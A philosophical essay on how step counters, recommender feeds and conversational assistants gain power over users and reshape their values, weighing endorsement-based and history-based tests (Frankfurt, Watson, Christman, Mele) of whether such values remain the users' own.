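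This makes power hard to measure. Emerson defines A's power as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, but a film-maker who has come to love one-minute clips doesn't resist. If we looked only at her present resistance, we would conclude that the platform's power had disappeared at the point where it had had the most effect. A better measure is how much she would have resisted by her earlier standards.

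### What makes the relation unequal

One source of inequality is knowledge. Lazar attributes the opacity of computational systems to secrecy, complexity and the inscrutability of the patterns that machine learning finds. OpenAI, for example, would not disclose GPT-4's training data or number of parameters. Only secrecy clearly favours the company, since its own engineers only partly understand systems that are complex and inscrutable. But a company can steer people without understanding them, because it can learn what works by running A/B tests on users who don't know they are test subjects. Each user sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

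Control of the setting matters as much. Brown describes how a social media feed cuts perhaps millions of available items down to about 500 for each user, scores them and puts them in order. In a simplified scoring formula he reproduces, the predicted probability of a like has a weight of 1, that of a comment 3 and that of a share 10. A 10% chance that the user will share a post therefore adds as much to its score as the certainty that she will like it. If the company lowered the weight for shares to 1, everyone's feed would change without any user having a say.

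The setting can include a person's relationships. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a teenager who changes how she behaves towards her friends to move up Snapchat's friend rankings. Snapchat ostensibly meant the rankings to describe friendships, but they also gave users a reason to treat their friends differently.

What a user would lose by leaving a technology may have little to do with money. A free service can be hard to leave if her friends use nothing else, or if it holds years of her records. Emerson's principle already accounts for such losses, because an alternative does little to reduce her dependence if she must give up something valuable to use it.

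The last source of inequality is the user's limited ability to complain, appeal, correct a decision or penalize the other party for it. Hamilton, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls the means of doing these things "antipower". His examples include the "Not Interested" option on many platforms and the setting that lets Apple's customers ask an app not to track them. These give users some control, but the companies designed them and can usually withdraw them. A complaint to a regulator that can fine the company gives better protection, because the company can't take that option away.

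These inequalities don't always occur together. A surgeon has a large power advantage over her patient because she knows far more and controls everything in the operating theatre. But she can't use it just as she likes, because the patient can get a second opinion beforehand and sue afterwards.

### When power becomes domination

The surgeon's accountability separates her power from domination. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In his standard example, a kindly master never interferes with his slave but still dominates her, because he could interfere whenever he liked. By contrast, an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard has lost an option but is not dominated.

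Hamilton argues that social media companies meet Pettit's conditions. He cites an experiment in which making people's Facebook feeds more positive or more negative shifted their own posts in the same direction. He also cites reporting that Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposals to limit inflammatory content because he feared for Facebook's profits. Hamilton acknowledges that later research has dispelled some of the fears about algorithms radicalising their users, but he thinks the companies still dominate users because domination requires only the capacity to interfere.

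That reply needs a small qualification. If research found that feeds hardly change anyone's beliefs even when companies try, this would be evidence against the capacity to change them. Hamilton's argument still holds for what feeds demonstrably can do, such as making a given subject more or less prominent.

Pettit also restricts interference to more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's situation of choice. Someone who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the metro does not interfere in his sense. Accidentally changing a reader's tastes is not interference either, but a company that could make the same change deliberately and with impunity would still dominate her.

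Maas (2025) argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that power is arbitrary unless something forces those who hold it to track the interests of the people subject to it. That requires enough transparency to check what the powerful are doing, a say for those affected, and regulation to ensure that this say doesn't depend on the goodwill of the powerful. Her main cases are systems that help decide on loans, healthcare and public benefits. The domination in these cases is clear, but it works mostly through people's interests and options. An applicant who can't get a loan normally still wants one. Even when a company dominates users by shaping their desires, this doesn't settle whether the resulting values are their own.

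### Can something without a will have power?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems can't dominate anyone, because domination requires an agent with intentions, and a system has none. They are writing about government, and they count it as a gain in freedom when a fixed rule replaces a police officer who decides whom to search, because citizens no longer depend on the officer's discretion.

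Sparks and Jayaram accept the reply that automated systems are tools of human power. If a bank's customers can't contest its lending algorithm and had no say in its design, the system merely carries out the bankers' will. But Sparks and Jayaram add that even a rule imposed by the powerful leaves less to whim than case-by-case decisions, since people can learn the rule and plan around it.

This defence works for a published traffic rule but is weak for a typical feed, because the operator keeps the ranking formula secret and replaces it whenever a new version tests better. Users can't learn the rule, let alone plan around it. If anything, such a system lets the operator exercise discretion over far more people than a staff of human editors could.

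Other philosophers deny that domination needs a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society, who could overpower men and women alike. Only male victims can count on the authorities to punish the mugger. Gädeke argues that this difference in standing dominates women, whether or not the mugger turns up. On her view, a system of laws and norms can dominate people without having a will. Lazar holds that only agents have power, and that social structures determine which agents have it. The claim about goal-shaping systems doesn't depend on who is right, because a company with its own aims normally runs a commercial feed or assistant.

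### The company or the system

In Lazar's view, when the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they have the power, rather than the system. But he thinks the system itself may exercise power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates at a speed and scale beyond their control. He regards conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. He adds that the agency needed to exercise power is quite different from moral agency and doesn't require consciousness.

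The answer depends largely on what counts as effective control. No employee approves an assistant's replies before the user reads them, but the company chooses the training, writes the standing instructions and can withdraw the model at any time. Similarly, a shop owner can train and dismiss a salesman but doesn't control what he tells each customer. So the company has power over how the assistant tends to behave across all its users, while the assistant may have some power in a particular conversation. Lazar's verdict is plausible for particular conversations but doubtful for the general tendency.

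It makes little difference to the user's position how the company and the system share the power. Maas treats the people who build and deploy a system as a group that has power over the user, even though no single programmer does. The company therefore can't argue that it doesn't control the system, that the system is not an agent, and that nobody has power over the user any more than the weather does. A company that learns of an effect and leaves the system running could also have done otherwise, which is what Lazar's test requires. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Lukes quotes, likewise argued that when people at the top of large organisations fail to act, the consequences are often greater than those of the decisions they make.

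### The user can always stop

John and Shelley could have stopped wearing their Fitbits. It may seem odd to say that anyone has power over a user who is free to stop, let alone dominates her.

Hamilton gives two replies. First, companies collect data through basic services such as email and document storage, so avoiding their algorithms would mean largely disconnecting from the internet, even for work. Second, someone who leaves social media still lives under politicians and laws that other people's feeds helped bring about. The first reply is convincing for services that people need for work, but much less so for a single app. The second shows that leaving doesn't free a person from the companies' power, but because it concerns the laws she lives under, it has little bearing on whether her values are authentic.

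Emerson's account suggests that the option of leaving reduces a company's power to the extent that the user can get what she values elsewhere. If she could quickly switch to an equally good service, the objection largely succeeds. If her friends or customers are all on one platform, being free to delete her account changes little. One departure also does the company little harm, so it can still act with near impunity. Many users leaving together would hurt it, and Emerson lists coalitions among the ways weaker parties restore the balance. In the made-up example, if all 100,000 film-makers acted together, the platform would depend on them as much as they depend on it.

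The option to leave protects a user only if she is able to want to leave, and a goal-shaping system may change that desire too. Someone who has come to feel that an evening without scrolling is wasted will not try to quit, however clearly the company explains how. Even if she does leave, she may keep the standard she learned from the system. A former user of a step counter, for example, can go on judging her days by how far she walked.

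Leaving remains relevant. Nguyen's walker who treats the step target as a tool still judges independently of the device, so the device's maker has very little power over them.

### A step counter, a recommender and an assistant

| | Step counter | Recommender | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel | Desires, within one activity | Beliefs and desires, through selection | Beliefs and desires, through advice; options, through refusals |
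| Scope | Narrow | Wide for heavy users | Potentially most of life |
| Cost of leaving | Usually low | High where contacts or income depend on it | Low for occasional use, higher with reliance |
| Answering back | User can ignore or reset the target | A few controls that the company provides | User can argue and instruct, but can't change the training |
| Power over the user | None to slight | Moderate to great, held by the company | Slight to great, depending on reliance |

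The step counter is the weakest case. The maker of a connected device may be able to change targets, badges and reminders from a distance, and so could do otherwise, as Lazar's test requires. But the device affects a small part of life, and the wearer can usually choose her own target. Pettit holds that something subject to a person's own will doesn't count as a hindrance to her choice, so a self-imposed target of 10,000 steps is not interference. John and Shelley are therefore borderline cases. Their values may have changed as much as Nguyen suggests, but only slight power was involved in changing them. If Shelley's health insurer set her premium by her step count, however, the insurer would have considerable power over her, through her interests, and the device would be its instrument.

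A recommender gives its operator a more substantial kind of power. The company controls the setting, can test changes on millions of people and can alter the ranking at will. How much power it has over a particular person depends on how much she relies on the recommender. Someone who looks at a feed for ten minutes a week is hardly subject to this power, whereas the documentary maker depends on a feed for her income, her audience and her sense of which films succeed. Accountability also varies from place to place, so the same company may dominate users in one country more than in another. Hamilton counts the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to do more to police their content, as a step towards reducing domination.

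Conversational assistants have the widest potential scope, since one person may consult the same assistant about her work, her health and her marriage. Lazar expects their power to grow if people come to rely on them for information in general, because they would then select and summarise information as well as direct the user to it. They also limit the user's options directly when a model refuses a request under vague terms of service and she cannot appeal.

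Unlike a feed, an assistant also lets its user disagree, ask for the opposing case or tell it to stop giving advice. She may influence the assistant more than it influences her, as the participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* did. Even if power can only go in one direction, this doesn't show that the user holds it, because her influence generally extends only to her own conversations. The company can release a new version that behaves differently with everyone, including her.

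The amount of power depends on the user as much as on the product. An assistant has almost no power over someone who asks it for recipes and would use another if it vanished. Someone who has made every serious decision with its help for two years, and no longer has anyone else to ask, depends on it heavily, while the company would barely notice if she left.

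## Testing a value by whether the user stands behind it

Someone who has made every serious decision for two years with an assistant's help may still live by values that are entirely her own. The obvious way to find out is to ask her whether she stands behind them. Several philosophical accounts hold that a motive is a person's own if it fits who she is now, whatever its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy calls these accounts "coherentist" and traces them to the intuition that an action isn't fully a person's own if she repudiates it even as she performs it. The accounts disagree about whether a motive has to fit her desires about her own desires, her judgement of what is worth doing, or her projects.

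### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people can want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act.

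Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. He identifies with that desire and distances himself from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The "wanton" addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug of his own free will, because the craving is the will he wants to have.

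Frankfurt was explaining free will, but Brown and others use his account to explain authenticity. The test is to ask the user, "Do you want this desire to be what moves you?" The person who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it would say no. Many other people have probably never asked themselves, and Frankfurt allows that adults can be more or less wanton. Their scrolling is neither authentic nor alien by this test.

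Asking someone whether she stands behind a value can also change whether she does. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and becomes frustrated with it only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. On reflection, she comes to endorse a desire to be a painter. Her answer is worth having, but it doesn't show what she stood behind before the colleague asked.

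A company can't find out what its users endorse by studying their clicks. Brown lists several reasons why someone might stop scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, the video may have caught his eye although he considers such things a waste of time, or he may not have watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. The company records the same behaviour in each case. Brown concludes that recommenders which rely on behaviour frustrate second-order desires by design. This is a little too strong, since the argument shows only that when such a system serves those desires, it does so by luck. How often it frustrates them is an empirical question, on which Brown cites an experiment where most participants set binding limits on their own screen time.

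Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that he called a person's higher-order preferences her "true self". Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) quotes an early formula of Dworkin's that defines autonomy as "authenticity plus procedural independence". This adds a formation test to the endorsement test, so a user must identify with her desire and must have come to do so through a process that meets certain conditions.

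### Watson's objection

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a person's higher-order desires should represent her, since they are only more desires. Suppose a reader wants to open the gossip page, wants not to be moved by that desire, and yet would also like to be an easy-going person who gives in to it. The last two desires only add to the conflict. She might not care which of them prevails, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

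Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson calls this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go any higher. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and explained it as a commitment made without reservation, when a person feels no reason to keep deliberating. Stopping there is no more arbitrary than no longer checking a sum once you have no doubt about it.

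This reply ends the regress but makes the test depend on people having no doubts, and they can lack doubts for bad reasons. It also seems unfair to people who have good reason to be ambivalent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is often inescapable for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions.

Watson replaces the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between desiring and valuing. Hunger, anger and habit can move a person toward something whether or not she thinks it is good. Her values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Watson thinks that people deciding what to do generally ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Any second-order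 volition follows from that judgement. The test of a user's value is then whether she would defend it, in a cool moment, as part of a good life.

The words "in a cool moment" matter because, as Watson points out, some desires make a person think their object worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and she regrets it afterwards. A user who defends her feed at midnight should therefore be asked again in the morning. Guilt can also mislead. In one of Watson's examples, a man raised to believe that divorce is always wrong is still averse to it, although he sees no justification for staying married. Similarly, a user may feel guilty about reading novels on her phone only because her parents despised idleness. If she wouldn't defend their view, her guilt doesn't show that the reading is alien to her.

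Watson's question may be too demanding. He later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that a person can freely do what she doesn't judge best. Someone can wholeheartedly spend an evening watching a trashy film while believing she should have phoned her mother instead.

Watson's account uses values to test desires, whereas the claim about goal-shaping systems concerns the values themselves. But he also observes that a person can disown some of her ends only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. Shelley can therefore test her step target against other things she cares about, such as music and her friends. The test is whether she would still defend the target after thinking about the cancelled dinners.

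### Fit with projects

In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams argued that some projects give a person reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up can be such a reason, whereas wanting a toothache treated matters only if one will be alive anyway. According to *Two Conceptions of the Self*, Williams calls a person's most central desires, plans and projects their character. Someone who loses these therefore loses part of their character as well as some options.

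In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Williams gives the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job in a weapons laboratory and points out that if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because the outcome would be better. Williams objects that a person who treats his deepest commitments as something to set aside whenever that would produce a better outcome becomes alienated from his own projects, actions and convictions.

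He was criticising a moral theory, but the step count works in a similar way when John and Shelley cancel a dinner with friends because they are short of the day's target. An occasional cancellation does a friendship little harm. But if they cancel whenever their count is too low, the friendship no longer organises their choices and is one of their projects in name only. A user can therefore also ask whether living by a value leaves room for the projects that give them reason to go on.

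Graff includes fit with a person's projects in a general account of autonomy, which has two conditions. First, the person must be able to act for "normative" reasons, meaning facts that actually count in favour of an action. A dentist's ability to stop a man's pain is a reason for him to visit her. If she bribed her way through dental school and can't help him, he only thinks he has a reason. Second, the person's decisions must cohere with her wider commitments, projects and life plans. Graff's main character, Alice, could sensibly spend her free evenings dancing or learning French. Once she has decided on French, she has a reason to spend her evenings on it that she didn't have before. She can change her mind, but she has to do so knowingly. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and one evening at a club barely affects how autonomous Alice's life is.

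Online algorithms can undermine users' responsiveness to reasons by presenting things that aren't reasons as if they were, such as false news or advertisements aimed at a user's irrational fears. The algorithms learn to increase clicks and time spent, regardless of whether the material they show gives users good reasons. Heavy use may also weaken the attention and memory that people need to recognise good reasons, though Graff mentions the research on this only in passing.

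His account of how algorithms undermine coherence is more original, because it applies even when the user acts for a good reason. One evening, an imaginary platform called Sharely shows Alice photographs of her friends at parties until she is dissatisfied with her evenings at home. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Seeing a band with a friend is a good reason to buy them. But the feed made this reason stand out when she was especially receptive to it, and the reason has nothing to do with the project she chose. Once the mood fades, she may feel alienated from the decision.

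Sharely could create the mood itself or detect one that Alice already had. To show that detection is realistic, Graff cites a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017. According to the document, the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

People also play on each other's moods. Graff adapts an example in which someone persuades a friend to give to famine relief by vividly describing starving children. That can be harmless, but it is more troubling if the speaker knows that his friend has thought hard about a limited budget and decided to support wildlife. A decent friend would appeal to such feelings only for reasons he thought particularly important. A feed is not limited in this way and can play on Alice's moods every time she logs in.

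Graff suggests that if this goes on long enough, Alice may begin to doubt her commitment to French, and eventually her picture of herself as someone curious about languages. Testing for coherence has a weakness here, because once she gives up French, how she spends her evenings fits her projects again, and she passes the test. Anyone judging her case should therefore ask which projects she had before she started using the platform, and whether she decided to drop them or just stopped pursuing them.

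Graff offers these examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the harm is common. He thinks a company acts wrongly if it predictably and avoidably puts its users' autonomy at risk, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong whether or not a particular person falls ill. That is a reasonable standard for judging Sharely's owners, but Alice can't use it to work out whether her new love of concerts is her own.

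### Departing from a value unnoticed

Alice could notice that she hasn't opened her French textbook for a month, but the hiring manager who uses a filter to shorten her list of applicants has no such clue. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan calls this manager Hallie and presents several versions of her case to show what goes wrong. He adopts David Brink's definition of authenticity, which requires a person to act on the ideals she reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time.

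In one version, Hallie has doubts about the filter and contacts the company that makes it, which replies that how the filter works is a business secret. In another, she uses a human assistant and notices that the shortlisted applicants mostly have white-sounding names and degrees from elite colleges. She asks why, and when he says he wanted the "right kind of people", she rejects his list. In a third version, she has never cared about fairness and is happy with the assistant's list. Her decision is then authentic, though it has few other merits.

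If someone asked the original Hallie whether she stood behind her shortlist, she would say yes, because she doesn't know that the filter may have been unfair. Karlan thinks a decision can be inauthentic even if the person had no way of knowing that it went against her values. The question therefore has to be whether she would stand behind the decision if she knew how the system had arrived at it. Karlan expects unnoticed departures from a user's values mainly when a decision is complex, an opaque algorithm does a moderate share of the work, and the user knows little about the technology.

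Hallie is still committed to fairness, but if the filter is biased, she is no longer running the fair search she set out to run, and she doesn't know it. People can gradually lose a project this way, through departures they don't notice, while the value behind it stays the same.

Another of Karlan's examples shows the limits of asking about fit. Georgia, a graduate student in philosophy, is wondering whether to go to law school. She is committed to reading a wide range of views first, so she searches online. In one version, a group of law schools has secretly paid the search company to favour articles that recommend law school. In the other, the ordinary ranking happens to produce the same articles. Karlan doesn't want to treat the two cases as equivalent. But Georgia's reading falls equally short of her commitment in both, so fit can't explain the difference, which lies in how the articles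 came to be in front of her.

### Alienated from what is one's own

Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that a person can stand behind a motive and not stand behind it at the same time. In her example, Sally is afraid of flying and knows that the fear is irrational, since planes are far safer than the cars she happily drives. But she considers the fear so important to who she is that ignoring it would feel like being untrue to herself, so she lets it decide where she goes on holiday. Killmister calls this condition "authentic alienation", and the paper's title refers to the neurotic characters Woody Allen plays in his films.

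Sally would count as fully autonomous by Frankfurt's test, since she wants her fear to move her. But if a motive is a person's own only if she isn't alienated from it, Sally's fear isn't hers. Killmister thinks each verdict is incomplete, because people endorse their motives in two separate ways. They can find a motive reasonable by their own standards, and they can treat it as a reason to act. Sally treats her fear as a reason to act but doesn't find it reasonable. On Killmister's account, both kinds of endorsement contribute to autonomy, so Sally is more autonomous in one respect and less in another.

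Some users are probably like Sally. A man might find his appetite for celebrity gossip ridiculous and still think of it as part of his charm. If an investigator asked him only whether he was happy with his reading, she would miss his criticism of it. If she asked only whether he thought it sensible, she might conclude that the app had imposed an alien taste on him. She should ask both questions and accept that the answer may be mixed. This doesn't defeat endorsement tests, but "I know it's silly" isn't enough to prove that a motive is foreign to the person who has it.

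### When the system shapes the answer

A more serious difficulty is that a system able to change what people want may also change what they endorse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypnotist who interferes with someone's second-order desires. Frankfurt's account depends only on how a person's desires fit together, so it can't distinguish the hypnotized person from someone who governs herself. Graff gives the more realistic example of a wife who willingly puts her husband's interests before her own because she was raised to. Her desires, values and projects may all agree with one another.

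In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a case like this, in which another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He accepts that both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, and compares them to two people who, unknown to each other, flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. This view of responsibility is defensible, but it doesn't do much to settle whether the value is the addict's own. A woman who wonders whether a company has given her the standards she lives by is asking a different question from who is to blame for her actions.

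A goal-shaping system can affect what its user endorses without a hypnotist's skill. The news app in the earlier example drew its reader from science to gossip. A reader who disapproves of the gossip she reads may eventually delete the app, while one who has come to approve of it will stay. A company that compares versions of the app by how many readers remain after six months will therefore tend to keep one that wins their approval. The company can select for approval in this way even though, as Brown's twelve-second video shows, it can't see approval in a record of clicks.

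A feed can also change what people endorse by misleading them about themselves. Brown describes Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. She notices that her feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must behave like one, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. The feed may reflect only the neighbourhood where she lives. Her progressive values are sincere, but she is trying to overcome a part of herself that may not exist. In Brown's happier example, Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, sees a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his feed and begins to take his bisexuality more seriously. Farah and Hao would both say that they stand behind their decisions.

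Conversational assistants can affect endorsement more directly. A user who wonders whether her new priorities make sense may well ask the assistant that helped her form them. If the system could have produced both the value and the user's endorsement of it, that endorsement is weak evidence that the value is authentic. None of this shows how often systems change what people endorse.

### What the test still catches

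A system often changes a person's behaviour without changing her judgement, and then asking her whether she stands behind a value works well. The test identifies the desire that keeps someone scrolling until two in the morning as alien to him. It can also work for Alice the morning after she buys the tickets, and for Hallie once she learns how the filter works. All three still have their own standards and can apply them once they have the time or the information.

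The test can also work when the system has changed one of the user's values, provided that it has left enough of the others unchanged. Shelley still has most of her old values and can judge her step counter by them. But someone who relies on one assistant for almost everything may have few standards that it hasn't influenced. The endorsement test is therefore least reliable where the system's power has the widest scope.

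For this reason, an investigator usually learns more from a "no" than from a "yes", although a "no" also needs checking. The user may be repeating her parents' or the newspapers' opinion of screens, or, like Sally, she may regard the thing she criticises as part of herself. It helps to ask more than once, at different times of day and after a week away from the product. It also helps to ask about a specific loss, such as the cancelled dinners, because a user can easily answer "Are you happy with your step target?" without thinking of anything the target has displaced.

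The documentary maker who now loves one-minute clips may pass every one of these checks. If she read an old funding application saying that she took up film-making to give people time to look at things, she might feel that she had lost her way, or she might find it naive. Her present outlook can't show whether she has matured or the platform has worn her down, so an investigator would have to find out how her view changed. Philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele look for the answer in that history.

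## Testing a value by how it was formed

Two film-makers could love one-minute clips equally and defend them in the same words, even if one spent years exploring what can be done in a minute and the other gave up longer films when a platform stopped recommending them. Their present outlooks match, so we can tell them apart only by their histories. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, adds that brainwashers could produce even a life that is coherent from beginning to end.

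A test of how a value was formed has to look for more than obstacles in a person's way. As Christman points out, hypnosis and subliminal messages make people want to do things without putting any obstacle in their way.

### Would she have resisted at the time?

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of Christman's original test. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

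1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, and his standard for rationality is low. A person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and her preferences must be transitive, so if she prefers opera to dinner and dinner to a walk, she must also prefer opera to a walk. He doesn't require her to have ranked everything she might want, because hardly anyone has.

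Suppose the documentary maker began with forty-minute films. The platform showed her when viewers left, and she started cutting her slow opening shots. If she would have tried to stop had she noticed that these cuts were changing what she admired in a film, her new taste fails the first condition. If she did notice and carried on, but was sleeping four hours a night to keep up with her upload schedule, her taste may not meet the second. It fails the third if she was telling herself that the clips were only trailers for her real work long after she had stopped shooting anything else.

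This test has an advantage over asking what she endorses today, because it relies on the resistance of her earlier self, whose standards the platform had not yet changed. But "her earlier self" is ambiguous when a change is gradual. She might accept every step from forty minutes to thirty, then to twenty and so on, although she would have refused at once if someone had shown her the whole path at the start. Christman's wording refers to the process of development, which suggests showing her the whole path. The test could then reject good changes, since many of them look alarming in advance. For example, a shy student might well resist if she saw the combative barrister she was going to become.

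Christman doesn't exclude any particular process. He says he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed by whatever process a critic names as destroying autonomy. A listener who likes surprises can therefore let an algorithm shape her taste in music, and the resulting taste may still be hers. This seems sensible for music, but it is less reassuring if she also hands over her ability to change her mind.

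### Mele's addict, and Ann and Beth

Mele presses this point with the example of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction from the inside. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. She was self-governing when she developed the desire but isn't while she has it. On Christman's original account, a desire that developed autonomously always remains autonomous. Mele adds that the rationality condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, and reports that Christman, in correspondence, wanted to require some rationality in the present as well.

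In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes a case of implanted values. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers with the same dean. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be more productive. When persuasion fails, he has psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth now enjoys her long days in the office, and if she reflected critically on her priorities, she would reach the same conclusions as Ann.

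Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs "psychological twins". He thinks we want to say that only Ann has her values autonomously, and that no account based only on the present contents of their minds can support that judgment. A manipulator can also leave Beth able to reflect, but make a value so central that she judges the rest of her life by it and seldom thinks to judge the value itself.

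Some philosophers deny that history matters, at least for moral responsibility. In another version of the story, the brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological double of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if she then maliciously injured someone, blaming her would be reasonable, because the injury would express real ill will, whatever its source. This leaves open whether her motive is authentic, as in the case of Frankfurt's willing addict. Mele also mentions the worry that such a drastic change replaces Beth with another person. That worry applies to few users of a feed, since they keep nearly all their other values and memories.

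On Mele's own test, a value is "compelled" if it arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing has left her unable in practice to eradicate it or weaken it significantly. These capacities may be fairly modest, and include being able to assess and revise one's own values. Even then, the value isn't compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has, or used to have, other values that would support her identifying with it and that were not themselves implanted.

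By this test, Shelley's step target is not compelled. She could probably give it up, and her earlier interest in her health would support at least part of it. The same is true of a taste for gossip that a reader picked up from an app, provided she could lose it. Mele's test therefore disqualifies values produced by brainwashing but almost none of those produced by ordinary consumer products. As Weimer notes, Mele describes only one way in which a value can fail to be autonomous, so passing his test doesn't prove that Shelley's target is her own.

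The addiction specialist passes it too, because she brought her craving about herself. Weimer considers this unacceptable. He requires that a person be able to recognise when new information calls for reviewing a value, review it rationally, and change it if she judges that best. She need not be able to shed all her values. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but their values can still be their own. Weimer imagines Luther receiving reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages behind his reforms. If Luther were too committed to take this in, we would begin to doubt that he controlled his convictions.

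We can apply this requirement to Shelley without knowing much about her past. Suppose a doctor tells her that walking 10,000 steps a day is damaging her knee. If she can consider the advice seriously and lower her target if she agrees, she has the kind of continuing control that Weimer describes. If she hears the doctor out but keeps walking as much because a day below target feels wasted, the value has begun to control her, even if she adopted it deliberately.

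### What if she learned the history now?

Christman later moved the imagined reflection from the past to the present. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the revised account, which Christman published in 2009. The person must have certain general competences, and her value is authentic if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting on it over a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how it arose and nothing distorting her thinking. Alienation here is stronger than a lack of enthusiasm. She would have to feel constrained by the value and decidedly want to repudiate it, because she couldn't make it part of an acceptable story of her life.

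To prompt this reflection, someone could show the documentary maker her old funding application, her early films and a record of which ones the platform promoted. She might say that she now understands how she came to love short clips and is glad of it. Or she might dislike the platform's methods but keep the taste, as a pianist can resent the aunt who forced her to practise and still love the piano. On Christman's revised account, the taste is hers in both cases. It is not hers if she concludes that the person who made those early films would never have become who she is now without being worn down, and she wants to be rid of the taste.

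But Beth would reflect with the mind she has now. Weimer suspects that the revised account can't deal with psychological twins for this reason. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she might be furious with him, though by the values she now shares with Ann, he rescued her from a life of distractions. Christman can reply that brainwashing counts as a factor that distorts reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly doesn't count endorsement or non-alienation under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. But Beth reasons as well as Ann does, and the only flaw in her reflection is that it starts from implanted values. If that is enough to disqualify it, whoever applies the test has already decided that the values aren't hers, and her reaction adds nothing.

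Quante raises the same problem by asking whose standards govern the imagined reflection. If they are the person's own, the test will miss a thorough manipulation. If they are general assumptions about what people reasonably want, the test no longer depends on her personality and biography, which it was supposed to respect. He also finds the threshold too low, because Christman excludes only deep alienation, and many people dislike a trait without wanting to be rid of it. Nor does he think a critical verdict is in itself heteronomous. A man who examines his love of gossip and disapproves of it is exercising his autonomy, even if he goes on reading gossip.

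### Could she have noticed the change?

Buijsman and colleagues apply the historical approach to people who make decisions with AI systems. They observe that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change of values authentic, but propose that the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it supports or undermines her "practical identity", the central commitments and values that structure how she sees the world, deliberates and acts. They offer this as a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't show that a value is authentic.

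How much the condition excludes depends on how strictly we read "in principle". The documentary maker could have compared this year's films with her first ones at any time, and almost anyone could discover a change in their values by rereading enough old letters and talking to friends. If that possibility is enough, the condition would hardly ever be violated. Buijsman and colleagues seem to mean something stricter, because they worry about people who absorb a system's biases without noticing and therefore can't actively endorse the result. They think users from outside Western, rich and industrialised countries are especially at risk, since systems such as ChatGPT tend to align with American norms and values. A more useful reading for a judge would be that someone paying ordinary attention to her own life could have noticed the change while she could still do something about it.

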